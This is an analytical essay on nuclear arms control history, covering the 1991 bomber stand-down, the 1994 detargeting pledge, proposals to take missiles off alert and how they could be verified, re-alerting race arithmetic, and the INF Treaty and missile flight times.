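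A state cannot secure that confidence entirely by itself, since a rival may learn to track its submarines and mobile missiles. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make this possible on the necessary scale, because mobile launchers could move between detection and attack, and small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines across an ocean. But he also notes that governments act on their perceptions. A rival that boasts of its tracking systems could undo much of the reassurance that a state gets from these forces, even if the systems do not work.

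## The 1991 bomber stand-down and the 1994 detargeting pledge

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take all its strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and give up most of its short-range nuclear weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011), he promised to do this whatever Moscow did, and invited the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded on 5 October with his own pledges. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin adopted the Soviet pledges for Russia and added to them. Without a treaty, these parallel announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, made thousands of weapons slower to use.

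### What each side did

American bombers had been on alert since 1957. The EastWest Institute reports that from 1959 to 1967 half of them were ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and about a third after that. The Air Force fitted the B-52 with explosive starter cartridges on all eight engines instead of two, to save a few minutes if Soviet submarines came close to the coast. The crews stood down the day after Bush's speech, and their bombs and cruise missiles went into storage.

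Taking the Minuteman IIs off alert took longer. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (1998), written by Bailey and Barish for the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, says the Air Force removed the panels that enabled a launch from the underground control centres and, over a few days, installed safety switches at the silos. It later removed the warheads and missiles, and destroyed the last silo at the end of 1997.

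Gorbachev took 503 land-based missiles off alert, including 134 with multiple warheads. He also promised to keep Soviet bombers off alert with their weapons in storage, but this changed little because, as Karas notes, Moscow had traditionally planned to put its bombers on alert only in a crisis.

The two presidents' measures also covered tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for battlefields and naval combat. Bush scrapped the ground-launched ones and removed tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises and said he would also remove the warheads from air-defence missiles and store them centrally. By May 1992 Russia had moved the Soviet tactical weapons in the other former republics to its own territory, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. By contrast, the two countries had needed nine years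 to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons signed in July 1991.

### Why both presidents could move so fast

As the Soviet Union broke up after the failed coup of August 1991, American officials worried about who would control thousands of small, portable warheads spread across republics that were about to become independent. Gorbachev shared this worry and had even less time to act. A treaty might not have come into force before the Soviet Union dissolved.

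Bailey and Barish say that the US military stood down the bombers to save money as well as to improve safety, and that it saved significant sums on training and guards by taking nuclear weapons off its ships.

Many of the weapons were also already due for retirement. START required the United States to eliminate the Minuteman IIs, so Bush was retiring them early. Bailey and Barish call this "deactivation" and reserve "de-alerting" for weapons that a country means to keep. By their count, the only American weapons de-alerted in 1991 were the bombers and some naval cruise missiles, most of which the United States later destroyed. They were hostile to de-alerting and had a reason to play down the precedent, but their distinction is fair. The initiatives show that governments will act quickly to delay the launch of weapons they no longer need, which only weakly supports later proposals to do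 the same with missiles meant to stay in service.

Neither president gave up the ability to retaliate, or even to fire quickly. Karas's figures for the late 1990s show no bombers on alert on either side, but 468 of 550 American land-based missiles and about 500 of 755 Russian ones were still on alert. Both countries also had submarine-based missiles on alert.

The stand-down added little decision time. Alert bombers had put less pressure on a president than any other nuclear weapon, because officers could send them into the air on a doubtful warning and call them back, and crews would attack only after further orders. The half-hour deadline came from missiles in silos, and the missiles both countries meant to keep were as ready as before. Standing the bombers down made accidents less likely and gave Moscow less reason to fear a surprise attack from the air, but it also removed a force that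 could react to a warning without committing anyone to war.

The attraction of reciprocal unilateral action is that each side can do what it is willing to do and invite the other to follow, without negotiating definitions or waiting for a legislature to ratify the result. The drawback is that a side gives up something it might have traded for concessions in a treaty. Bailey and Barish objected on these grounds to the early retirement of missiles covered by START II, the next treaty, because Russia would get the American cuts without having to make its own.

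Unilateral restraint works best when the side that moves first would be content to act alone, as Bush was. If both sides still value the weapons, each may want to slow down only if the other does, so the events of 1991 offer little evidence about whether they could agree on a tempo limit.

### What outsiders could check

Satellite photographs can show bombers waiting beside a runway or a silo that engineers have blown up, but not whether someone has removed a panel from an underground control room. The initiatives had no inspections of their own, though START later provided some for long-range weapons.

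Nobody outside Russia could count its tactical warheads, which are small and stored in guarded bunkers. Blair's 1997 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, put the number at 22,000. Outside estimates today are mostly between 1,000 and 2,000. Russia has probably dismantled most of the warheads that make up the difference, but no foreign inspector observed the dismantling.

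The dispute over these weapons has lasted for decades. American officials complained in 2004 that Russia had not kept all its promises about its ground forces' weapons. Moscow replied that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Blair had warned in 1997 that Russia might one day send tactical weapons to Belarus, and in 2023 the Russian government said it was doing so. The United States is also moving away from Bush's initiative by developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines.

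### Bomber alert since 1991

The bomber stand-down has lasted better. The EastWest Institute found that all American and Russian strategic bombers were off alert in 2009, and neither government has since announced a return to day-to-day alert, so both fleets are probably still off alert in late 2026. The evidence is weaker for Russia. It has used its strategic bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine since 2022, so satellite pictures of crews loading missiles now give little indication of nuclear readiness.

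The United States has prepared to return bombers to alert but has not ordered it. In 2017 General David Goldfein, then head of the Air Force, said the service was getting ready in case it had to put B-52s back on round-the-clock alert. In 2023 a commission set up by Congress recommended planning for part of the future bomber fleet to be on continuous alert. According to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*, the Air Force's latest bomber campaign has the more modest aim of getting more aircraft fit to fly by speeding up depot maintenance and the supply of spare parts, and the B-1 no longer carries nuclear weapons.

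Low readiness has its own risks. The EastWest Institute mentions a bomber that crossed the United States with nuclear cruise missiles that its crew did not know were armed. Some people blamed the lower alert level, which had meant less training and attention to nuclear work.

### Missiles without targets

On 14 January 1994, in Moscow, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at any country. This pledge, known as detargeting, covered every long-range missile on both sides, so it sounds like a bigger step than the 1991 bomber stand-down.

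A long-range missile flies to coordinates held in a computer. Weapon-system computers store several targets or sets of targets, and a control setting selects among them (White House, 1994). Until 1994, the everyday setting for American missiles came from the war plan. Under the detargeting pledge, the two types of Trident submarine missile and the land-based Peacekeeper would hold no target. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance system aligned, so the Air Force set it to a point in the ocean.

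Russia's method is less certain. Blair testified that its missiles were set to a "zero flight plan" but kept their wartime targets in memory. The General Staff could restore those targets on every silo-based missile in ten seconds, with a single order over a computer network called Signal-A. In *Strategic Detargeting* (The Moscow Times, 1994), the Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer instead thought that Russian missiles received their targets along with the launch signal, in which case Russia had very little to detarget.

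Officials estimated that re-aiming the missiles would take longer than Blair did, but not by enough to matter. On the day of the announcement, an American official told reporters in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994) that it was "a matter of minutes". Igor Sergeyev, who then commanded Russia's land-based missiles, said much the same on American television a year later. For submarines, there may be no delay at all. According to Blair (2007), the onboard computer loads the wartime targets as an ordinary step in firing a submarine missile, while the crew prepares the weapon.

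Detargeting therefore gave leaders no more time to decide. A delay of hours would at least have reassured the rival, as de-alerting is meant to do, but a delay of ten seconds was too short for that.

### The case for the pledge

There was a stronger case that detargeting made accidents less deadly. Blair accepted that an American missile launched by a malfunction would land in the ocean, but he said a Russian missile launched by accident would switch automatically to its main wartime target. A Russian expert told the EastWest Institute in 2009 that missiles in what he called the "zero launch" mode could not be fired at their assigned targets. The two statements about Russian missiles are hard to reconcile, and only the Russian military knows which is right.

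A launch caused by malfunction alone is a different danger from a false warning. In the false alarms of 1979 to 1995, the fear was that a leader would believe the warning and deliberately order a launch. The crews would then have restored the targets as part of carrying out the order.

Officials also defended the pledge as a sign of how the two countries regarded each other. The American official at the Moscow briefing called it a confidence-building measure and was astonished that Russian generals had discussed the details with the Pentagon. Those talks may have mattered more than the pledge. Four years later, White House spokesman Mike McCurry conceded that missiles could be re-aimed as quickly as experts said, but argued that such an agreement reflected a country's doctrine (White House, 1998).

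Politicians claimed much more. In January 1995 Clinton told Congress that no Russian missile was pointed at American children. Waller (1997), in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, compared such statements with Sergeyev's television interview, broadcast by CBS two days before that speech, in which he said that detargeting did not affect his ability to destroy the United States. The exaggeration was harmful because it made the slower and more expensive work of changing the missiles themselves look unnecessary.

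### A delay in hardware and a setting in software

Reporters at the 1994 briefing asked whether each country would watch the other detarget. The official said no, and that the question of verification "didn't really come up". He compared detargeting with the removal of bombs from bombers, which had no inspections either. The comparison was legally sound, since both were parallel national decisions, but it was misleading because detargeting is physically easier to reverse. Someone can retarget a missile by sending a message. To put bombers back on alert, people at one base after another have to fetch weapons from a bunker, load them and keep crews beside the aircraft. That takes hours at least, and a satellite may detect it.

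Vladimir Kozin, an arms control counsellor at the Russian foreign ministry, thought that detargeting could be verified. In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* (1994), he described tamper-proof tags on each missile's computer, which the other side could read by satellite link. He admitted that the idea would hardly work for submerged submarines. A larger weakness is that even a perfect tag would report a change of targets only seconds or minutes before a launch, which could cause panic and leave the other side little time to do anything useful. A faulty tag could also cause new false alarms. A promise to keep a human in control of a nuclear decision has a similar weakness if only software enforces it.

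At a summit in May 1997, Yeltsin announced a concession to the members of NATO. In the English translation, he promised that the missiles aimed at them would "have their warheads removed". The Jamestown Foundation reported that officials in Moscow then explained he had meant only to replace the targeting programs. Removing the warheads would have meant sending crews to each silo, and sending them back to reverse it. Replacing the targeting programs could be undone in minutes or less, and Russia had already taken that step with NATO's nuclear-armed members.

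The United States and China made their own version of the pledge on 27 June 1998. *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* (Diamond, 1998) reports that Beijing had long insisted that Washington also promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Beijing dropped the condition, and Clinton said that the deal would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. Ten days later, the Pentagon told reporters that nobody had yet worked out any details, according to a briefing quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*. At the time, China generally kept its silo-based missiles without fuel or warheads, which would delay a launch far longer than having to change their targets. The pledge did not cover this practice, so China did not break a promise to Washington when it later began loading its new silos.

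Detargeting has outlived most of the agreements of its period. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another or at any other state. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and within days President Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher level of duty. This didn't break the pledge, which had never limited how ready the missiles were to fire.

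## Proposals to take nuclear missiles off alert

Detargeting did nothing to slow a crisis because a crew could undo it in seconds. Other proposals from the 1990s would have changed the missiles themselves, so that making them ready to launch again took hours, days or weeks. These proposals are the most direct attempt to limit how quickly governments can launch nuclear weapons they intend to keep, but neither the United States nor Russia has adopted any of them for such missiles.

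### The 1997 plan and its successors

Bruce Blair published the best-known plan in *Scientific American* in November 1997 with Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University. As Karas summarises it, the United States would act first and alone. It would withdraw the warheads that most threatened Russian silos, which were the 500 W-87s on Peacekeeper missiles and about 400 W-88s on Trident submarine missiles. It would also immobilise its Minuteman missiles, halve the number of Trident submarines normally at sea and leave four warheads on each submarine missile. Submarine crews would change their routines so that they needed about a day to prepare to fire.

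Blair believed that American submarine missiles, which could hit silos with little warning, were Russia's most compelling reason to keep its own missiles ready to launch on warning. If the United States gave up the means for a sudden strike, Russia would have less reason to prepare for one, and Blair and his two colleagues expected Moscow to respond by taking most of its missiles off alert. They thought the United States could safely go first because its submarines at sea would still deter any attacker.

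Bailey and Barish replied that most of the plan was really early disarmament, since START III, a treaty then under discussion, would probably have removed many of the same weapons. This is a fair description of the warhead cuts, because a missile with four warheads can be launched as quickly as one with eight. It is less accurate for the immobilised Minuteman missiles and the one-day delay for submarines, which would have slowed the launch of weapons that the United States meant to keep.

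Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* later ranked the options by how much delay they offered. The United States could start at once by flipping the safety switch in each Minuteman silo and sending Trident submarines to sea without inverters, electronic devices that crews fit to the launch tubes. Reversing these steps for most of the force would take about 24 hours. Within one to three years, each country could separate its warheads from its missiles and store them nearby in empty silos and launch tubes. Each would have a reserve of about 500 warheads that would take days to weeks to restore. Within four to six years, the warheads could move to depots on land, and restoring most of them would take weeks or months.

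Blair was most cautious about the depots. The further apart a country keeps its warheads and missiles, the easier it is to confirm that they are off alert, but the more damage a rival could do by cheating. A few hidden weapons might destroy a whole stockpile if it were kept in a handful of depots. He therefore wanted countries to use depots only after inspectors could account for every warhead, other nuclear powers had joined and everyone had agreed on rules for re-alerting.

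Other groups, including the EastWest Institute, took up the idea. The institute brought American and Russian experts together in Switzerland in June 2009 and sorted weapons by how soon they could fire. Weapons on high alert could fire within minutes, those on medium alert within hours, those on low alert after several days' notice, and de-alerted weapons only after a much longer period, such as weeks. The institute wanted to start with little verification and add more as arsenals shrank, which fit its preference for changing doctrine over technical fixes.

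*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, proposed taking missiles off alert in five phases. Talks and presidential statements would come first, inspectors would then gain experience with part of each force, and a treaty would come at the end. In an illustrative first step, the United States would take two thirds of its Minuteman missiles off alert and Russia would do the same with all its SS-19s, which it already planned to retire. This would cut the number of missiles on alert from 446 to 185 in the United States and from 159 to 127 in Russia. Each country would still have at least 660 warheads ready to fire, so the first step would do more to test the procedures than to slow a war.

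In 2015 a commission set up by Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, called on the United States and Russia to drop launch on warning immediately and begin a phased stand-down of their missiles. The commission, chaired by James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, also wanted a longer-term agreement barring every nuclear-armed country from high alert, according to The Simons Foundation's *Former Commander of U.S. Nuclear Forces and International Military Experts Call for End to Hair-Trigger Alert*. A critic writing for War on the Rocks called the proposal a stepping stone to total disarmament and said it overlooked the strategic value of forces on alert. In 2018 Global Zero proposed a plan for the United States alone, in which submarines would need 24 to 72 hours to prepare a launch and the Minuteman force would come off alert and be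 retired within ten years.

Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for the same goal at the United Nations. Since 2007 Chile, New Zealand, Nigeria, Sweden and Switzerland, later joined by Malaysia, have sponsored a General Assembly resolution called "Decreasing the Operational Readiness of Nuclear Weapons Systems". The resolution calls for practical steps towards taking all nuclear weapons off high alert, but avoids the word "de-alerting". The Assembly adopted it in 2007, 2008 and 2010, with what Kristensen and McKinzie describe as overwhelming support. India has sponsored a similar resolution since 1998. General Assembly resolutions like these are not binding. The sponsors' strongest argument is that an accidental nuclear war would harm their people too. They also point out that the nuclear powers accepted lower readiness as one of thirteen disarmament steps at a treaty conference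 in 2000.

### Five ways to delay a launch

Karas's study for Sandia examines the individual measures more systematically than any other public study. The table shows the delay each measure would cause, how a rival would check it, and what the rival would learn.

| Measure | Delay gained | How a rival would check | What the check would reveal or miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from land-based missiles | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for large numbers | Inspect a sample of missiles; put sensors on silo doors | Shows whether a missile carries warheads; misses spare warheads stored elsewhere |
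| Disable power or guidance | Hours, or days at most | Inspect a sample; put sensors on silo doors | Shows the disabled part; ruling out a backup would require secret design details |
| Block silo doors | Hours for each silo | Inspect the door mechanism | Shows the mechanism; satellites alone might mistake fake rubble for real |
| Restrict mobile missiles in garrison | Hours | Inspect bases often; sample missiles in the field | Could give away where dispersed missiles are hiding |
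| Delay submarine launches | Hours to a day if crews keep missiles unready; a day or more if submarines patrol out of range | No method for unready missiles; for patrol areas, ask a submarine to surface | Gives away one submarine's rough position for a time |

Removing warheads gives the longest delay and is the easiest measure to check. Under the START I treaty, American and Russian inspectors already counted the warheads on a sample of each other's missiles. Bailey and Barish explain that covers hid the shape of the warheads, so inspectors learned only whether each space was occupied. This would be enough to show that a missile was empty. But a plan to withdraw only the W-88 would require inspectors to identify that type of warhead, which might reveal secrets of its design.

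A government also has to decide where to put the warheads it removes. A few depots would be easy to guard but easy to destroy. Warheads moved around on trucks would be harder to hit, but the risk of theft would be greater. Blair suggested using empty silos, which are about as well protected as the silos the warheads came from. He also wanted foreign monitors to watch the stored warheads, but Karas saw little benefit in monitoring them. A country that cheated could load spare warheads from somewhere else, so inspectors would still have to check the missiles.

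Russian critics complained about the cost. Vladimir Belous, a Russian analyst whom Karas cites, said that each missile would need an electronic dummy in place of its warhead so that crews could monitor the missile's condition. He also wanted each of Russia's 19 missile divisions to have a secure store, costing several million dollars, for about 180 to 200 warheads. Karas was not persuaded, because Russia had already agreed in principle to take most of these missiles out of service, and it was unclear why the warheads had to stay near their bases if reloading them all would take weeks anyway. Blair estimated that the United States had so little loading equipment and so few trained crews that restoring the whole Minuteman force would take years, a much longer delay than most advocates were asking for.

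Disabling the power supply or guidance system would be cheaper, but a rival would have to be sure that the missile had no backup. Bailey and Barish warned that some missiles might not work properly when crews turned the power back on, much as light bulbs tend to fail when switched on. A government that doubts its retaliatory missiles will restart is less likely to leave them off.

Crews could block a silo by disabling the mechanism that opens its door or by piling rocks on top. Bailey and Barish thought that explosives could clear the obstruction quickly. Karas, however, worried that a conventional attack might destroy the bulldozers Russia needed to reopen its silos. Maintenance crews would also have to clear the door for every repair, and Russia's ageing liquid-fuelled missiles needed more repairs than American ones. The rocks would also obstruct inspectors who came to count warheads.

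Russia's mobile missiles can fire from inside their garrison shelters, whose roofs open. Crews could block the roofs or disable the launchers, but the vehicles would still need to be able to drive away, because even conventional cruise missiles might destroy a launcher that stayed in its shelter. Once the missiles had dispersed, inspectors would have to find some of them to confirm that they were still disabled, but the missiles depend on concealment for protection. The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, so it could not accept the same restriction in return.

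Submarines present the hardest choice. If both countries removed warheads from submarines in port, the United States would lose little, because its submarines in port were already off alert. Russia, which relied on firing some of its submarine missiles from the pier, would lose much more. Removing warheads from submarines at sea would defeat the purpose of hiding the submarines. Bailey and Barish point out that each one would have to return to port or meet a supply ship before it could retaliate.

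A simpler option is for submarines on patrol to stay at the lower readiness that American crews already used on the way to their stations. This costs almost nothing and keeps the submarines hidden, but outsiders cannot see whether it is being done. Karas concluded that Russia would be unlikely to stand down its land-based missiles in exchange for an American promise about submarines. Bailey and Barish added that crews who rarely practised going to full alert would make more mistakes when they had to do it.

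The United States could keep its submarines at least a day's travel from where their missiles could reach Russian targets, and Russia could verify this by occasionally asking for one to surface. Russian observers would fly out, confirm its position and wait for an agreed period before reporting home, by which time the submarine could be hundreds of kilometres away. Russia could not offer the same arrangement because it kept few submarines at sea and their missiles could reach the United States from close to home.

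At the EastWest Institute's meeting, Feiveson challenged the assumption that a rival must be able to see every de-alerting measure. If a government secretly makes its own missiles slower to fire, its leaders are less likely to launch by mistake, and an enemy cannot exploit a delay it does not know about. This is a good answer to the fear that de-alerting invites attack. But a hidden delay does not reassure the rival, so it cannot prompt the Russian response that the 1997 plan was meant to produce.

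### Sandia's criteria

Karas judged the measures by five criteria. Visibility meant the other side could confirm the change. Expense covered the cost of making and monitoring it. Survivability balance meant neither side's forces should become much easier to destroy than the other's. Timing equivalence meant both sides should need about the same time to return their forces to alert. A measure also had to help, or at least not hinder, reductions under the START treaties. He added that moving warheads should not make them easier to steal.

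He found no measure that convincingly met all these criteria, mainly because Russia depended so much more than the United States on land-based missiles. If both countries emptied their silos, Russian missiles could no longer escape an attack by launching early, but the American submarine missiles that threatened them would still be ready. Visibility also conflicted with survivability. A silo's fixed location allows inspectors to examine it but also allows an enemy to destroy it, while a submarine survives because nobody can find it.

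Timing was also hard to balance. A Russian SS-18 carried ten warheads, so Russia could restore more warheads for each missile it reloaded. The United States could respond by putting bombers back on alert, which would take days instead of weeks. A fair agreement would have to trade limits on American submarines and bombers for limits on Russian land-based missiles. Karas feared that working out such a trade could take as long as negotiating a START treaty and could also slow the treaty talks.

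Blair acknowledged that his verdict depended on how strictly one applied the criteria. He thought that a few hundred survivable warheads would deter any plausible attacker. On that view, Russia could gain little from hiding some warheads or re-alerting a day early, so modest inspections and unequal timing would be tolerable. Opponents who thought deterrence required thousands of warheads and a wide choice of targets had reason to apply every criterion strictly. Better engineering could make some measures cheaper or easier to inspect, but it could not settle the disagreement over how many warheads must survive an attack.

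### The re-alerting race

The most common objection to de-alerting concerns what would happen once a crisis began. Suppose that two countries, A and B, have taken all their missiles off alert. A starts to restore its missiles and needs *T*<sub>A</sub> hours. B notices after *d* hours, starts immediately and needs *T*<sub>B</sub> hours. A is ready after *T*<sub>A</sub> hours and B after *d* + *T*<sub>B</sub> hours, so:

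*hours A is ready alone = d + T*<sub>B</sub> *− T*<sub>A</sub>

Suppose country A needs 12 hours to put its missiles back on alert and country B needs 24. If B notices 6 hours after A starts, and starts at once, A's missiles will be ready 18 hours before B's. A could then attack B's missiles before B can launch them. B's leaders know this and may feel pressure to strike with whatever they have ready before A finishes.

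| Case | A needs | B needs | B notices after | A is ready alone for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours |
| Faster detection | 12 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour | 13 hours |
| Equal timing | 24 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Equal timing and faster detection | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Better monitoring helps much less when the two sides need different amounts of time to return their missiles to alert. Even if B, the slower side, noticed A's preparations immediately, A would still be ready alone for 12 hours. If both sides needed the same time, A would be ready alone only for as long as B took to notice. Starting first would not put B ahead unless it could hide its preparations for more than 12 hours. If A noticed after six hours, it would still finish six hours before B. Unequal timing therefore gives the slower country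 a reason to start early and in secret, or to refuse the agreement altogether.

Russian experts made this objection to the EastWest Institute. They feared that whichever country restored its forces first might take the chance to strike, and said that equalising restoration times while controlling the process was "almost an insoluble task". Sabotage could make nominally equal times unequal.

Longer delays give the two governments more time to talk before either can attack, even if the side that starts first keeps the same lead. If both sides need 24 hours to restore their missiles and B detects A's preparations after six, B has 18 hours' warning before A can fire. If both need only six hours, B finds out just as A becomes ready. A can fire six hours before B in both cases. In practice, restoring the hundreds of missiles needed for a disarming strike would take much longer than restoring one,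 which would also give inspectors more chances to notice.

Bailey and Barish thought that governments would spend peacetime trying to shorten their re-alerting times. Crews would practise reloading and might neglect safety precautions, and each side would worry that the other had become faster. They also expected the United States to hesitate to re-alert in a crisis, because its leaders would know that doing so looked like preparation for war. Foreign inspectors might lose access when they were most useful, since a government under threat would tend to see them as enemy agents.

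Ford (2010), in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, argued that de-alerting could even reduce decision time. Leaders with missiles on alert can wait until late in a crisis before doing anything provocative, but leaders whose missiles are off alert have to decide much earlier whether to begin returning them to alert. Ford observed that supporters of de-alerting were concerned with the minutes after a warning, and opponents with the days before one.

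His point is sound, but re-alerting missiles is less dangerous than launching them, because a president can order crews to stop reloading missiles but nobody can recall one after launch. Moving the hard choice earlier is therefore usually worthwhile, unless the side that re-alerts first can win the war. In that case, the decision to re-alert is almost as consequential as a launch.

Blair replied that today's forces would also race to re-alert in a crisis, and Kristensen and McKinzie call the usual objection a "straw man" for the same reason. American plans already provide for sending more submarines to sea and loading bombers, while Russia would move mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Kristensen and McKinzie would prefer a race that took three months to one that took three hours. Keeping missiles on alert therefore does not prevent a race, but a race between de-alerted forces could still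 be more dangerous, because a country that falls behind today still has hundreds of missiles ready to fire, whereas a fully de-alerted country would have none.

The better reply is that some forces should be able to survive an attack even if they cannot fire at once. In the original example, A would still be ready alone for 18 hours, but a survivable reserve on the other side would prevent A from using that time to escape retaliation. Walter Slocombe, a former senior Pentagon official who opposed making a prompt launch physically impossible, reached almost the same conclusion in a paper for the EastWest Institute's meeting. He wrote that a race is dangerous because each side fears that losing it would leave it at a decisive disadvantage. The race would matter much less if neither side could gain a decisive advantage by preparing. Slocombe saw this as a reason to strengthen forces and their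 communications rather than disable missiles. The EastWest group concluded instead that survivable forces could stay at low alert throughout a crisis.

Kristensen and McKinzie tried to show how few weapons would have to survive an attack. In their simplest example, each side has ten silos, each holding a missile with ten warheads, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying any one missile. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one missile survives, with enough warheads to hit ten cities.

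They also estimated that if both countries had taken all of their actual 2012 forces off alert and one had then attacked by surprise, 37 Russian or 88 American warheads would have survived in silos. The 37 Russian warheads alone could have caused more than 115 million casualties in American cities.

These figures make a disarming attack look reckless, but they rest on favourable assumptions. The simple example assumes that each silo's survival is independent of the others, although an attack on command posts could leave every surviving missile without orders. The second estimate counts warheads that survive in silos, but the first phase proposed in the same study would move some warheads to a central store that one attack might destroy. Kristensen and McKinzie dealt with this by leaving other missiles on alert during that phase. The United States also has a large reserve at sea, and a Pentagon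 report that they obtained concluded that even a much larger Russian force could not prevent American retaliation. Russia has less assurance that it could retaliate, so it would probably need to keep more submarines at sea and more mobile missiles in the field before it could safely stand down its silos.

Like a promise to wait out an attack, de-alerting would leave a government with less use for software that judges missile warnings in seconds. The government would want software that watches for signs of re-alerting, because noticing sooner would reduce the other side's head start. The EastWest Institute mentions a suggestion in a RAND study to put sensors on American silos, so that Russia could learn within seconds that a door had opened. A false report from such a system could start a race to re-alert, but officers would have hours to find the mistake if no missiles had secretly stayed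 on alert.

Karas also noted that if nuclear weapons take longer to use, a country may feel freer to start a conventional war and seize territory before its opponent can make a credible nuclear threat. A tempo limit on nuclear forces could then lead countries to move other forces faster.

### Why governments declined

In its 1998 defence review, Britain set its patrolling submarine's notice to fire at days instead of minutes. It refused to end continuous patrols or store the warheads ashore, because sending a submarine to sea in a crisis could look like escalation and storage ashore would make the force more vulnerable. The longer notice was easy to adopt and required no agreement with other countries, but they could not verify it. Britain could accept the delay because its submarine would probably survive even if it did not fire quickly.

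The Pentagon rejected de-alerting in April 1999. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress that many of the measures were unverifiable, and that verifiable ones such as removing warheads would be dangerous to reverse in a crisis. Barack Obama promised during his presidential campaign to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert". His administration considered lower alert rates in its 2010 review of nuclear policy but decided against them, reasoning that an enemy might attack before re-alerting was complete. In the same review, it called for giving the president as much time as possible to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

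Outsiders cannot fully test these judgments. Kristensen and McKinzie found that almost no public studies modelled the race that officials feared, and that the studies that apparently did were secret. Cartwright and Eugene Habiger, who had both led US Strategic Command, supported de-alerting after they retired. Habiger told the EastWest Institute that the obstacle was the lack of a political decision, and that the engineers who designed the missiles should work out how to slow them down. Their support suggests that the measures were technically possible but does not prove that a race would be safe.

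Russian officials had less reason to be interested. According to the EastWest Institute, many Russians first encountered the idea when their country was poor and negotiating from weakness, and saw it as part of an effort to take away their nuclear deterrent. NATO was expanding, and the United States was developing missile defences and accurate conventional weapons that might hit warheads in storage. Feiveson thought it would be folly for the United States to attack nuclear missiles with conventional ones, but a Russian planner could agree and still hesitate to store warheads in a few known places.

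The United States and Russia came closest to an agreement on weapons they already planned to destroy. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. In Helsinki in March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to give Russia until the end of 2007 to eliminate these missiles, provided that both countries deactivated theirs by the end of 2003. The United States preferred to do this by removing the warheads. Karas thought this much more promising than de-alerting. Neither country would need to restore the missiles in a crisis, so unequal re-alerting times would matter little. The agreement also covered the missiles that created the most pressure to fire early, including the Russian SS-18 and the American Peacekeeper, each with ten warheads.

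The deactivation depended on START II, which never came into force. Russia would accept it only if the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, survived. The United States withdrew from that treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The United States still retired its Peacekeepers between 2003 and 2005, but it planned to keep each missile on alert until its turn to be retired. Kristensen and McKinzie found that in 2012 Russia was still loading as many warheads as possible on each land-based missile.

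The United States and Russia still keep the option to launch on warning, and conditions for an agreement to make their missiles slower to launch have worsened. Since New START expired in February 2026, neither country has had a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles, so even the measure that is easiest to verify would require new arrangements. In its 2023 report to Congress, the Strategic Posture Commission said that China's military build-up, Russia's expanding regional nuclear forces and Russia's invasions of Ukraine had fundamentally changed the security environment since 2009.

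China's build-up also makes the race harder to prevent. In 1998 Karas could set China aside because it had few long-range missiles and no known ability to launch them on warning. Neither is true now. If only the United States and Russia stood down their missiles, each would need a reserve that could survive an attack by a third country whose missiles were still ready to fire.

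## The INF Treaty and the removal of short-flight missiles

Rivals can gain time by making missiles fly further, rather than by delaying their launch. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in December 1987 by signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty stayed in force for 31 years and is the best example of rivals giving up modern weapons that left the other side little time to decide.

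### The SS-20 and the Pershing II

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile in 1976. It carried three warheads about 5,000 kilometres and travelled on a large truck, which made it hard to find. From deep inside Soviet territory it could hit any capital in western Europe but not most of the United States, and European governments feared that Washington might stay out of a nuclear war fought on their soil. NATO responded in 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the allies agreed both to accept new American missiles and to support talks on limiting the Soviet ones. NATO planned to put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany, and 464 slower cruise missiles there and in four other countries. When the first Pershing IIs arrived in November 1983, the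 Soviet negotiators walked out.

The Pershing II alarmed Soviet leaders because it was fast, and accurate enough to threaten buried command posts. Soviet officials often put its flight time at six to eight minutes and claimed that its range was about 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow. US officials gave the range as about 1,800 kilometres, which would have left it some 200 kilometres short of the city.

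A rough estimate of flight time helps in judging these claims. Over a short distance, a ballistic missile on the path that needs the least energy flies for about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *R* is the distance in metres and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The times in the table also account for the Earth's curvature, which lengthens the longer flights, but not for the extra time while the engines burn.

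| Distance | Flight time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 5 to 6 minutes | Lower limit of the INF ban |
| 1,000 km | 8 minutes | Roughly Minsk to Berlin |
| 1,800 km | 11 minutes | Pershing II at its official range |
| 5,500 km | 22 minutes | Upper limit of the INF ban |
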